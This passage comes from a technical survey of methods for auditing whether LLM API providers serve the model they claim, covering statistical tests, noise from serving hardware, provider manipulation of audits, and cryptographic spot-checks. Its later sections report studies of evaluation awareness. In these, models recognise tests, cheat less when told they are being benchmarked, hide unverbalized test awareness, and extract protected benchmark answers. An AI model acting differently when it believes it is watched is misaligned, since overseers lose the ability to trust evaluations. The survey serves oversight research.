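The simplest rule raises an alarm when a token appears in the old batch but not the new one, or the reverse. With two tied tokens and three new answers, this rule raises false alarms too often, because an unchanged service gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. Ten new answers would reduce that to 0.2%. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead stored 50 answers to each of five border inputs, collected three new answers to each, and averaged the total variation distance between the old and new answers.

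This test reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The best text-only rival, the Hamming test at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67, 30 times as much. After a single step of fine-tuning, the new test's AUC was still 0.87. Tests that use log-probabilities remained slightly better. These figures come from nine models and cover smaller changes than the earlier benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with the previous table.

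In a trial on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, 78% of the endpoints had at least one border input. The search could not start on two others because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token the model produced. A separate trial checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of them has a public explanation. The provider Together AI had recorded that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

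Tests with border inputs have the same weakness as tracking log-probabilities, because they compare the service with its own past behaviour. The auditor also cannot easily reuse border inputs on a different model, because a border input for one model is barely more likely than any other input to be one for another.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller cannot run the model's weights but can usually query the original developer's service. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses that service as the reference and compares the two services' answers to questions about obscure numerical facts. If a model always gives 1,340 metres for the height of a little-known hill that is really 1,290 metres high, the error helps identify the model because another model is unlikely to repeat it.

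The questions must be moderately hard. In a comparison of four models, other models matched the reference's answers to common questions 78% to 96% of the time, so these questions distinguish models poorly. On the most obscure questions, the reference repeated its own answer 39% to 45% of the time. On questions between these extremes, it repeated itself 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched it 44% to 79% of the time.

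The auditor sets the alarm level by asking the reference every question a second time and measuring how often its answers change. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer to 4.3% of 681 questions. Fang and colleagues take a 99% upper confidence bound on this rate, here about 6.4%, and flag a service if its number of mismatches would be improbable at that rate. With 681 valid answers, the threshold for flagging is a mismatch rate of about 8%. If a substitute model disagrees on 30% of the questions, 1/H² is about 15, so a few dozen questions give strong evidence and several hundred leave little doubt.

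Among 16 commercial models, the test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price range, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model had not been replaced. Auditing GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions. The test was then run on 28 endpoints across six reseller platforms and flagged seven endpoints, six of which were selling Claude models. The two highest mismatch rates, both on one platform, were 44% and 48%.

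The test is robust because its result does not depend on style, answer length or most word choice, so a new system prompt that triggers the Hamming test usually does not trigger this one. For the same reason, a provider could alter a model's tone or its willingness to refuse requests without triggering the test, as long as the model still recalled the same facts.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, chose prompts with the opposite property. They request random digits or coin flips, where models show strong and distinctive biases, and train a classifier on the replies. To set the number of queries before contacting the suspect service, they measure how quickly the error rate falls with one to four replies from known models, then extrapolate. For instance, if the error rate is 20% with one reply and halves with each additional reply, six replies bring it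 below 1%. Their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers selling the same model. They attribute this to compression and low-level software differences, so the test is sensitive to how a provider runs a model as well as to which model it runs.

### Which limit each failure reflects

A lack of computing power does not explain the failures in these experiments. The best explanation for the missed 16-bit and 8-bit copies is that the differences were small and the tests used too few answers. Tests that use log-probabilities or border inputs detect tiny changes with very little computation, which would be surprising if a computational barrier hid those changes. This evidence is indirect for compression, because the benchmark behind it used random noise and removed weights, not rounding. Benchmark totals fail because the test class is too narrow. The classifiers may have failed because their class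 contains no good test or because the search did not find one.

The cryptographic limit applies only to undetectable watermarks like that of Christ and colleagues, not to the frequency-shifting one in the Hamming experiments.

| Change | Test | Access | Measured result | Limit behind the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | Hamming | Text from both models | Power 100% for most pairs, about 75% for some Llama pairs | Number of answers |
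| Different model | Obscure facts | Text from both models | 155 of 155 detected | No misses |
| Fine-tuning | Hamming | Text from both models | Power above 50% after 42 steps | Number of answers |
| Fine-tuning | Log-probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | Detects one step; LoRA is harder | Size of the change, and access |
| Fine-tuning | Border inputs | Text at the lowest temperature | AUC 0.87 after one step | Size of the change |
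| Compression to 4 bits | Rank | Text, and the reference's weights | Average power 0.39 to 0.64 | Number of answers |
| Compression to 8 bits | Rank | Text, and the reference's weights | Average power 0.05 to 0.13 | Small difference, few answers |
| Compression to 8 bits | Benchmark total | Text | Llama-3 70B loses 0.33 points on MMLU | Test class too narrow |
| Watermark that shifts frequencies | Hamming | Text from both models | One of the changes behind the 77.4% median | Number of answers |
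| Undetectable watermark | Any efficient test without the key | Text | No measurement; negligible advantage in theory | Computing power and the secret key |
| 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | Hamming | Text from both models | Much weaker than for the other changes | Small difference, or one the kernel ignores |

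## What if the reference is noisy, drifting or badly chosen?

Tests based on border inputs or reported probabilities can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so they may also raise an alarm when an honest provider moves a model to new hardware. Most of the theorems so far treat the reference as one fixed distribution, but two honestly served copies of a model rarely have exactly the same distribution, and a service can change unintentionally. The auditor may also have chosen the wrong reference.

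### Why honest copies differ

A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A machine that kept only three digits would compute 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would compute 100 + 0.8 and round the result to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions for every token.

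According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the order depends on the type of graphics card, the low-level programs that run on it (kernels), and the number of requests the server processes together (the batch size). The batch size varies with how busy the server is, so the same prompt can lead to slightly different probabilities at noon and at midnight. In some models, which send each token through only part of the network, other customers' text in the batch can affect which part handles it.

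These differences matter most when two tokens are nearly tied, because they can then change which token the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times. The model always took the most likely token, yet it produced 80 different answers. Horace He and his colleagues also showed that special kernels can remove much of this variation, but only while the model, software and hardware all stay the same, which an auditor comparing several companies can't count on.

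### Two engines with the same weights

Price and colleagues measured how much the serving software alone can change a model's output. They ran identical weights of a small Qwen model on vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to run language models. Each engine generated 512 stories of 500 tokens from the same prompt. The estimated total variation distance between the engines was 0.586. At that distance, an auditor who knew both engines' exact probabilities and saw one story from an engine picked by a coin flip could name the right engine 79% of the time.

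About half of this distance comes from the rule that each engine samples only from the 20 most likely tokens. The engines sometimes rank different tokens twentieth, and a story containing a token that one engine excludes has probability zero under that engine. The rest comes from small differences in the probabilities of tokens that both engines allowed, typically about 5% per token. If these differences are independent, over 500 tokens they add up to about 0.05 × √500 ≈ 1.1 on the logarithmic scale, so the engines' probabilities for a whole story typically differ by a factor of three. By the same arithmetic, the engines would be about 0.14 apart on texts of only 50 tokens. A provider that had promised to stay within 0.1 of the published weights on such texts could break its promise just by switching engines.

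| Measurement | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Story prompt, 20 likeliest tokens | 0.59 |
| Programming prompt, 20 likeliest tokens | 0.37 |
| Story prompt, 5 likeliest tokens | 0.86 |
| Story prompt, 100 likeliest tokens | 0.45 |
| First set of stories, scored again in batches of 256 | 0.36 |
| First set of stories, scored again in batches of 1,024 | 0.42 |

The programming prompt gives a smaller distance mainly because the model is more certain of each token in code, and the engines disagree less when the model is certain. Price and colleagues attribute the drop in the last two rows to batch size. However, those scores also used the 100 most likely tokens instead of 20, which removes some of the mismatches, so batch size may explain only part of the drop.

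How the probabilities are computed also matters. SGLang's function for scoring finished text uses a different code path from text generation, and it assigned probability zero to 37% of the stories that SGLang had just generated. Price and colleagues therefore replayed each story through the generation code, one token at a time.

### Measuring the noise floor

An engine is at distance zero from itself, but noisy probabilities make the estimated distance positive. Suppose each reported probability is off by about 2%, independently for each token and each query. Two readings of the same engine on 500-token texts would then give a false distance of about 0.24, called the noise floor. If the auditor averages 100 readings of each probability, the error falls to 0.2% and the noise floor to about 0.025. The query bound for noisy probabilities already includes the extra queries needed for this averaging.

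Repeating a measurement averages out the noise but leaves any real difference. Price and colleagues showed this with attention backends, which are interchangeable programs for one step of a transformer's calculation. They compared two pairs of backends whose probabilities differed by about the same amount in single readings. With more repeats, the estimated distance for one pair kept falling in line with the noise floor. One side of that pair was the software's automatic setting, which had chosen the same backend as the other side. The estimate for the other pair levelled off above zero, so those two backends have different distributions.

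An auditor can do the same with a service if the repeated readings are close to independent. They may not be, because successive requests can share the state of a server, and Price and colleagues found small correlations between their own repeats. A distance that remains after averaging shows that two systems differ, but both may still be acceptable ways to run the model.

### Replaying an answer with a shared seed

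Random sampling is a much larger source of variation than rounding, and Karvonen and colleagues remove nearly all of it by fixing the random choices. Many engines, including vLLM, choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is noise from a distribution that makes each token win with the right probability. A number called the seed determines all the noise. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore recompute the totals and see which token should have won.

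Suppose two tokens have scores of 3.0 and 2.8, and the seed adds 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to the second. The totals are 3.1 and 3.7, so the second token is chosen. Rounding errors of 0.01 on the auditor's computer would not change that. If the provider returned the first token, the test would record the gap of 0.6 between its total and the second token's. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and limits the influence of extreme ones. In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the auditor's exactly.

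The table gives the test's AUC against honest setups for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The cache holds intermediate results that a model reuses while generating text.

| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cache rounded to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

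The temperature change is hard to detect because, with the noise fixed, a slightly different temperature rarely changes which token is chosen. At false-alarm rates below 1%, the test detected this change no better than guessing, even with 10,000 tokens. A simpler measure, the average surprisal of the tokens under the reference, detected it. The shared-seed test also detected it within a few thousand tokens when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider. Accepting a wider range of setups therefore reduces the test's power to detect small changes.

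Karvonen and colleagues also propose a more sensitive check, in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activity with its answers. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But this record shows only that the right model processed the text, because a provider could produce the text another way and then run the model over it.

A shared seed could also let an auditor detect an otherwise undetectable watermark. The watermark of Christ and colleagues replaces the sampler's random numbers with numbers generated from a secret key. To an auditor who knows which random numbers the service should have used, a watermarked answer would look like one generated with the wrong seed, which takes about 100 tokens to detect. This doesn't contradict the proof that the watermark is undetectable, because the proof assumes that the auditor never sees the sampler's random choices.

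To do all this, the auditor needs the weights, the exact prompt format, the sampling settings, the code that turns a seed into noise, and the seed for each request. Sampling at temperature zero uses no noise, so the auditor needs no seed. A customer can already check an open model this way.

### Published weights, an earlier snapshot or a written specification

With such a precise test, an auditor has to be clear about what the service is supposed to match.

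| Reference | What a detected difference means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The service does not run these weights with the auditor's settings | Faults in the weights themselves |
| Earlier snapshot of the service | Something has changed since the snapshot | Anything wrong from the start |
| Written specification | The service broke a stated rule | Any change that the rules don't mention |

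Published weights are the most exact of these references, but they do not determine the answers alone. Providers usually put a system prompt, instructions that the customer may never see, before the customer's text. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving an open Llama model, replaying about 500,000 tokens from each at temperature zero. One company's answers were close to those of the researchers' own 16-bit copy, and another's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it had advertised. The other three were further away. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference. An auditor who looked only at the size of the difference might have accused both of compressing the model.

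A snapshot includes the hidden system prompt, so it also works for closed models. Comparing the service with a snapshot flags repairs and improvements as well as faults, so someone still has to decide which kind of change has occurred. Auditors should keep the original snapshot. If they replace it every month and accept monthly changes of up to 0.01 in total variation distance, the service can move by 0.12 in a year without an alarm.

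A specification can fix technical details, as Karvonen and colleagues' does for the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed. It can also state rules for behaviour, for example that the model must refuse a certain kind of request. Breaking such a rule matters directly to customers, and the provider can still change everything else. But someone has to grade the answers, and graders may disagree. The published weights may also break the rule, in which case a service that matches them perfectly still fails.

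Tools and memory make all three comparisons harder. If a service searches the web, its answers can change overnight while the model stays the same. If it keeps a memory of earlier conversations, the first nine audit prompts may change the answer to the tenth. The earlier theorems assume independent answers, so their sample sizes no longer apply. An auditor can switch these features off or open a new account for each batch, but then tests something simpler than what customers use. A model's tool use can also be what differs from the reference. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2, compared coarse tool-calling statistics from companies serving the model with those from a reference version. Some companies' statistics were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference's, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

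### Drift that nobody intended

A model's behaviour can also change for reasons other than saving money. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before the company identified the faults. Anthropic reported, in an account that Chauvin and colleagues cite, that 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected at the peak. One bug kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The same year, xAI's Grok had three incidents involving altered system prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to rogue employees or bad updates.

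When a fault affects 16% of requests, the service's answers come from a mixture of the healthy and faulty distributions, and the mixture's distance from the healthy distribution is at most 0.16. If each request independently has a 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, 18 requests give a 95% chance of reaching one. That may be enough to detect a fault that produces something unmistakable, such as Thai characters in an English answer. If the fault only shifts the frequency of common words, the mixture reduces each shift to 16% of its size, and the auditor needs about 39 times as many answers as when every request is faulty. An auditor with a single account may never see the fault if the system always sends that account to the same healthy server.

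The snapshot must also predate the fault. If the auditor had recorded the reference while the fault was active, the repair would have set off the alarm.

### Deciding which differences count

An auditor can choose a test that reacts strongly to some changes and weakly to others. Zhang and colleagues wanted to detect substituted models but ignore changes in settings that save a provider no money. In audits of 80 replies each, their random-number test flagged 78% of cases where a different base model answered and 8% where the same model ran at a neighbouring temperature. It never flagged an unchanged configuration.

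The test is less specific for larger changes of setting. It flagged 30% of large temperature changes, 60% of changes to temperature zero, and 61% of changes in reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works before it answers. If providers changed the effort setting four times as often as they substituted a model, about three quarters of the flags from these two causes would come from changes in effort. Because the test also reacts to changes of setting, a flag by itself is not evidence of fraud. Zhang and colleagues point out that customers can see changes in effort in the number of tokens on their bill, so an auditor can check for them before accusing anyone.

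Statistical significance doesn't settle the matter either. If a feature appears in 50% of the reference's answers and 51% of the service's, comparing 100,000 answers from each will usually give a p-value below 0.0001. The p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the two rates were equal. Whether a difference of one percentage point matters is a question about effect size, which does not grow with the number of answers.

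Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, report the effect size and the p-value separately. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the answers are within one batch and between two batches. The effect size is the difference between these two sets of similarities. They get the p-value by shuffling the answers between the batches, as in log-probability tracking. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" count as nearly the same answer, so harmless rewording has little effect. For the same reason, a non-significant result shows only that the test found no shift in meaning, and the two distributions may still differ.

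The tolerance should be based on the customer's needs and on measurements of honest variation, but these can conflict. Karvonen and colleagues ran their 30-billion-parameter Qwen model honestly with Hugging Face's software and compared it with their vLLM reference. Leaving out tokens that the reference's settings excluded, the average gap per token was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the version with 4-bit weights. A tolerance wide enough for every honest program would have let through some of the compression the test was meant to catch. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the main comparison and argued that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable.

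They also suggest a way to set the limit. The auditor deliberately makes a change that customers would barely accept, such as rounding the cache to 8 bits, measures the changed service's score, and flags only services that score higher. This limit is easier to defend than an arbitrary distance such as 0.1, because anyone can reproduce the change and judge its effects.

### Monitoring for months

An auditor who tests a service every day with a false-alarm rate of 5% should expect about 18 false alarms a year, even if the service never changes. Dividing the 5% among 365 tests keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%. But each test uses only that day's evidence, so a small, lasting change may never trigger an alarm.

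A sequential test accumulates evidence and lets the auditor check it after every answer. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed one for a different kind of cheating. Providers charge by the token, and there is more than one way to split a text into tokens, so a provider could report a longer split than the model really produced. The auditor has the model's probabilities and uses them to estimate how many tokens the text should contain on average. If Eᵢ is the reported number minus this estimate for answer i, the auditor starts with M₀ = 1 and updates

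Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ · (1 + λEᵢ),

where λ controls how much each answer counts and is small enough that M never becomes negative. M behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair if the provider is honest. Someone who starts a fair game with one dollar and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. The auditor therefore raises an alarm when M passes 20 and keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% for the whole audit. In the experiments, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers.

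The same method can monitor behaviour. Suppose 30% of the reference's answers are longer than 300 words. Let E be 0.7 for a long answer and −0.3 for any other, and take λ = 1. Each long answer then multiplies M by 1.7, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.7, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 if the rate is still 30%. If the rate is 50% from the start, M passes 20 after about 35 answers.

The auditor can add a tolerance by subtracting 0.35 instead of 0.30, so that the game favours the auditor only if the rate exceeds 35%. With λ reduced to two thirds, detecting a rate of 50% then takes about 64 answers. The tolerance also covers most of the error in the reference rate, which is typically about 1.5 percentage points if the auditor estimated that rate from 1,000 recorded answers.

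For long-term monitoring, the auditor must also restart the test regularly. In the version without a tolerance, M shrinks by about 9% per answer while the service is honest. If the rate jumped to 50% after 1,000 honest answers, M would take more than 1,000 further answers to recover and pass 20. An auditor who restarts every month and divides the 5% equally among the twelve months must raise the alarm level from 20 to 240. A change to 50% at the start of a month would then take about 63 answers to detect.

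## What happens when the provider or the model responds to the audit?

Every test so far assumes that the answers the auditor receives come from the same process that serves customers. A provider that recognises audit requests can break this assumption by answering them from the reference. Suppose the deployed model is at distance t from the reference, and the provider does this for a fraction r of audit requests. The auditor then samples from a mixture at distance (1 − r)t from the reference. If r is 1, no test has any advantage over guessing, however much computing power the auditor has, while customers still receive a model at distance t.

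Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that regulators normally have to tell a company about an audit in advance. They also cite criticism of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which behaved differently during the study than before it. The study's results may therefore not describe what users normally saw, though the difference alone does not show an intent to deceive.

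### A provider that changes its model after the audit

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that answers honestly during the audit and may switch models afterwards. The new model must repeat the old answers on the audited inputs, because the auditor could ask those questions again. The auditor wants to limit the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

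Suppose a lender decides on 1,000 applicants, 300 from one group and 700 from another. The auditor checks 10% of each group and finds that the lender approves half of them. If the lender's next model can be any function at all, it could approve everyone else in the first group and reject everyone else in the second, for approval rates of 95% and 5%. It could also do the reverse. After the audit, the gap can therefore lie anywhere between −90 and +90 percentage points, a range of 1.8. In general, the range is

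2 − (s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has checked. Neither the choice of people within a group nor their answers appear in the formula. An auditor who draws people at random, with the right number from each group, therefore does as well as one who chooses every query cleverly. The split between groups does matter a little. A hundred queries spent entirely on the smaller group would reduce the range to 1.67.

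An auditor can bound a less flexible model's behaviour more tightly. Godinot and colleagues illustrate this with a "dictionary", a model that stores a limited number of labels and answers no to everything else. If the lender's model can store only 50 approvals and the auditor has found 20 of them, at most 30 remain. The range is then 30/300 + 30/700, or about 0.14.

The relevant property is capacity, which Godinot and colleagues measure by how well a type of model can fit random labels. They compared linear models, small neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, auditing 10% of each. The range grew with capacity, and for the most flexible models it came close to its maximum of 2 on two of the datasets. They also prove that choosing queries cleverly helps an auditor little when a model can fit any answers on the audited inputs and predict the sensitive attribute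 almost perfectly on the other inputs.

A single audit covers almost none of the prompts a language model accepts, so it guarantees nothing about what the provider runs next. It still measures the model that was running at the time. If the provider later switches models, an auditor who keeps sending new requests will sample from the new one, provided the requests look like other users' requests.

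### Labelled data that the provider has not seen

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider a provider that recognises the whole audit and alters its answers to appear fair. The auditor holds a set of inputs with correct labels and flags the provider if its answers disagree with the labels more often than a set limit. If the provider knows the labels and the limit, it can always choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass. The labels help only if the auditor keeps them private. An auditor whose reference is a set of published weights cannot keep the reference's answers private, because the provider can compute them for any prompt it recognises.

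With private labels, the provider's best strategy is to change as few of its true answers as possible. Let τ be the largest distance from the labels that the auditor accepts, and δ the distance from the labels to the nearest perfectly fair set of answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that the auditor never detects the manipulation if δ = 0 and always detects it if δ = τ. Their printed formula for values in between has a sign error that can give probabilities above 1. With the sign corrected, the formula gives a detection rate for 1,000 answers of about 52% when δ is 5% of τ, and 98% when it is 10%.

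These rates depend on the assumption that the provider's true answers are equally likely to lie anywhere within distance τ of the labels. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, nearly all points within that distance lie close to the boundary. The theorem therefore in effect assumes that the provider's real model is already about as inaccurate as the auditor will tolerate, so almost any change takes it over the limit. A provider with a more accurate model can make some changes that the auditor won't notice.

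The experiments are less encouraging. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from American census data and to label photographs of celebrities. The simulated providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the number of queries rose from 100 to 5,000, the gap they could conceal shrank to zero for recognising a smile, but not for the other tasks shown.

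More data may not help the auditor, because the number of answers the provider can alter grows with the sample. Suppose the auditor tolerates errors on 20% of people, the provider's model makes errors on 15%, and each altered answer adds an error. With 1,000 people in two equal groups, the provider can alter 50 answers, enough to move one group's approval rate by 10 percentage points. With 10,000 people it can alter 500, enough to move the rate by the same amount. The auditor needs a tighter limit on errors, which is possible only when the task is easy, such as recognising a smile.

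### Substituting another model part of the time

A provider may also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If a random fraction q of requests goes to a model R at distance t from the reference P, the probability of each answer y shifts by q(R(y) − P(y)), so the distance between the mixture and the reference is exactly qt. The number of answers the auditor needs depends on the kind of difference, as the two earlier examples of one-per-cent differences show.

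| Share of requests substituted | Advert in 1% of R's answers and none of P's | R says yes 51% of the time and P 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 230 | 27,000 |
| 10% | 2,300 | 2.7 million |
| 1% | 23,000 | 270 million |

The table gives the number of answers needed for an advantage of 0.9. For the advert, this number grows as 1/q, because one sighting is still conclusive. For the small bias, it grows as 1/q², because the bias shrinks with q but the random variation that hides it does not.

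An event can move from one regime to the other as q falls. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of R's answers and 0.01% of P's. If a tenth of requests go to R, the phrase is about 11 times as common as it would be under P alone, and a few sightings are strong evidence. If one request in a thousand goes to R, the phrase is only 10% more common, and the auditor has to detect a small bias in a rare event. This probably helps explain why, with a tenth of the answers substituted, Mei and colleagues' search for very odd answers still worked while the Hamming and rank tests had no power.

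The provider's savings shrink in proportion to q as well, so a provider that cheats to save money has little reason to make q very small. The figures also assume that every request has the same chance of substitution. If a tenth of accounts always received the cheaper model, the auditor would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance of including an affected one.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can respond to an audit even if its provider is honest. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports three measures of this ability for GPT-5.2.

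| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that its alignment is under test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests |
| The model reasons about how it is overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

GPT-5.2 therefore distinguishes tests from real use with an advantage of about 0.94 on a single conversation. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

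This measure shows what a model can recognise when asked, which may differ from what it notices while answering. But if a model behaved well exactly when it judged a conversation to be a test, then at GPT-5.2's rates its other behaviour would appear in at most 1.1% of test conversations and about 95% of real ones. This is the same mismatch as in the example of the self-driving car in snow, except that the trigger here is a conversation that looks like real use.

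Auditors cannot rely on a model's output to show whether it has detected a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of tests, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 likewise described significant rates of evaluation awareness that was "not always verbalized".

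An auditor with the weights might look in the model's internal activity for unspoken awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier of internal activity separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7. But such a classifier can rely on features of the prompt that played no part in the model's own judgement.

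In a harder test, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open Qwen model to add a section sign to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to leave that belief out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from internal activity recorded before it appeared, but none of the three families of methods they tried did so reliably. The sign is also an imperfect label for the belief. With a system prompt that identified the model as one that uses the sign, it appeared in nearly all answers to the MMLU exam, in 5% of answers to one set of harmful requests, and in 15% of answers to real WildChat conversations.

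### Does recognition change behaviour?

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude models in a programming environment that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. An auditor who announced the test to Fable 5.2 would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of about five. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

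Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an investigation of internal activity suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader can't correct the audit's results. Donnelly and colleagues tested different methods on a smaller model, but the failures they found are also a reason for caution about these readings of internal activity.

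Other experiments found smaller or different effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite two that added or removed statements of awareness in models' reasoning. This barely changed open models' answers in one experiment, but changed how often models took covert actions in the other. Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave together reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

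Recognising a test can also inflate a model's scores for ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained its protected answers. In those cases, the score does not measure how well the model searches.

These findings show that current models can tell many tests from real use, and that at least some change their behaviour when they recognise a test. They don't give a general correction factor, because the size and direction of the change vary with the model and the test.

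### Making tests resemble real use

The obvious remedy is to remove the cues that let the model recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two sources of the model's suspicion that it is being tested: the task and the environment in which the model performs it. Only suspicion caused by the environment makes the test misleading, because if real customers also set a suspicious-looking task, the model will be just as suspicious in use. To isolate the effect of the environment, the institute ran tasks from its own staff's use of a coding assistant in the test environment.

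Replaying logged conversations keeps most of the real setting. In OpenAI's replays, all three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites involved may have changed and the untested model could damage live systems. OpenAI's researchers therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses. To check the simulation, they gave a third model, the distinguisher, one real and one simulated continuation and had it pick the real one. It was right 88% of the time at first, but only about half the time, no better than chance, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood then, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. A stronger distinguisher might still detect a difference.

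Small differences between the replay system and the live one can cause large errors in predicted rates. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The rate predicted from replays was 1.7 in every 100,000 conversations, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers traced most of the error to differences between the two systems.

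Replays require the provider to share its logs or run the audit itself. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 2.4 when the replays used WildChat, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent logs.

An auditor can also grade logged answers that the model gave to real customers, which leaves no audit for the model to detect. This works only after release, and only if the provider supplies a complete and unaltered record. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite work showing that a company can make itself look fair by choosing which decisions to publish. Even an honest provider's record may leave out important uses. OpenAI's main study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed the company to use their data. Conversations that customers saved themselves would give the auditor an independent check. If the same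 prompts get different answers when sent from an audit account, a two-sample test can reveal the special treatment.

### Proofs on a random share of requests

Cryptography offers a way to check that customers and auditors receive the same model. In verifiable computation, a provider proves that it ran a stated program correctly without revealing the program's secret inputs, here the weights. Proving every answer would be far too slow. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, therefore ask for proofs on a small random share of requests:

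1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. For every request, the provider records the scores behind each choice of token and returns a commitment to this record with the answer.
3. The auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer, and reveals its identity only after receiving the answers.
4. The provider proves that the recorded scores produce the answer, and how far they are from the scores that the committed model gives at full precision.

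The provider learns which requests came from the auditor only after it can no longer change the answers or the records. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, which the shared-seed test of Karvonen and colleagues requires.

Step 4 reports a distance because hardware introduces rounding errors even when the provider is honest. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues measured how often the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions exceeded 0.1. It did so at 0.017% of steps when the provider honestly used 16-bit numbers, 1.7% with 8-bit numbers, and 11% when a model with 8 billion parameters was substituted. The auditor flags an answer if the distance exceeds a limit like this at too many steps. Across four models and three sets of questions, this test caught 1.3% to 10.3% of answers generated with 8-bit numbers and 42% to 99% of answers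 from a smaller model.

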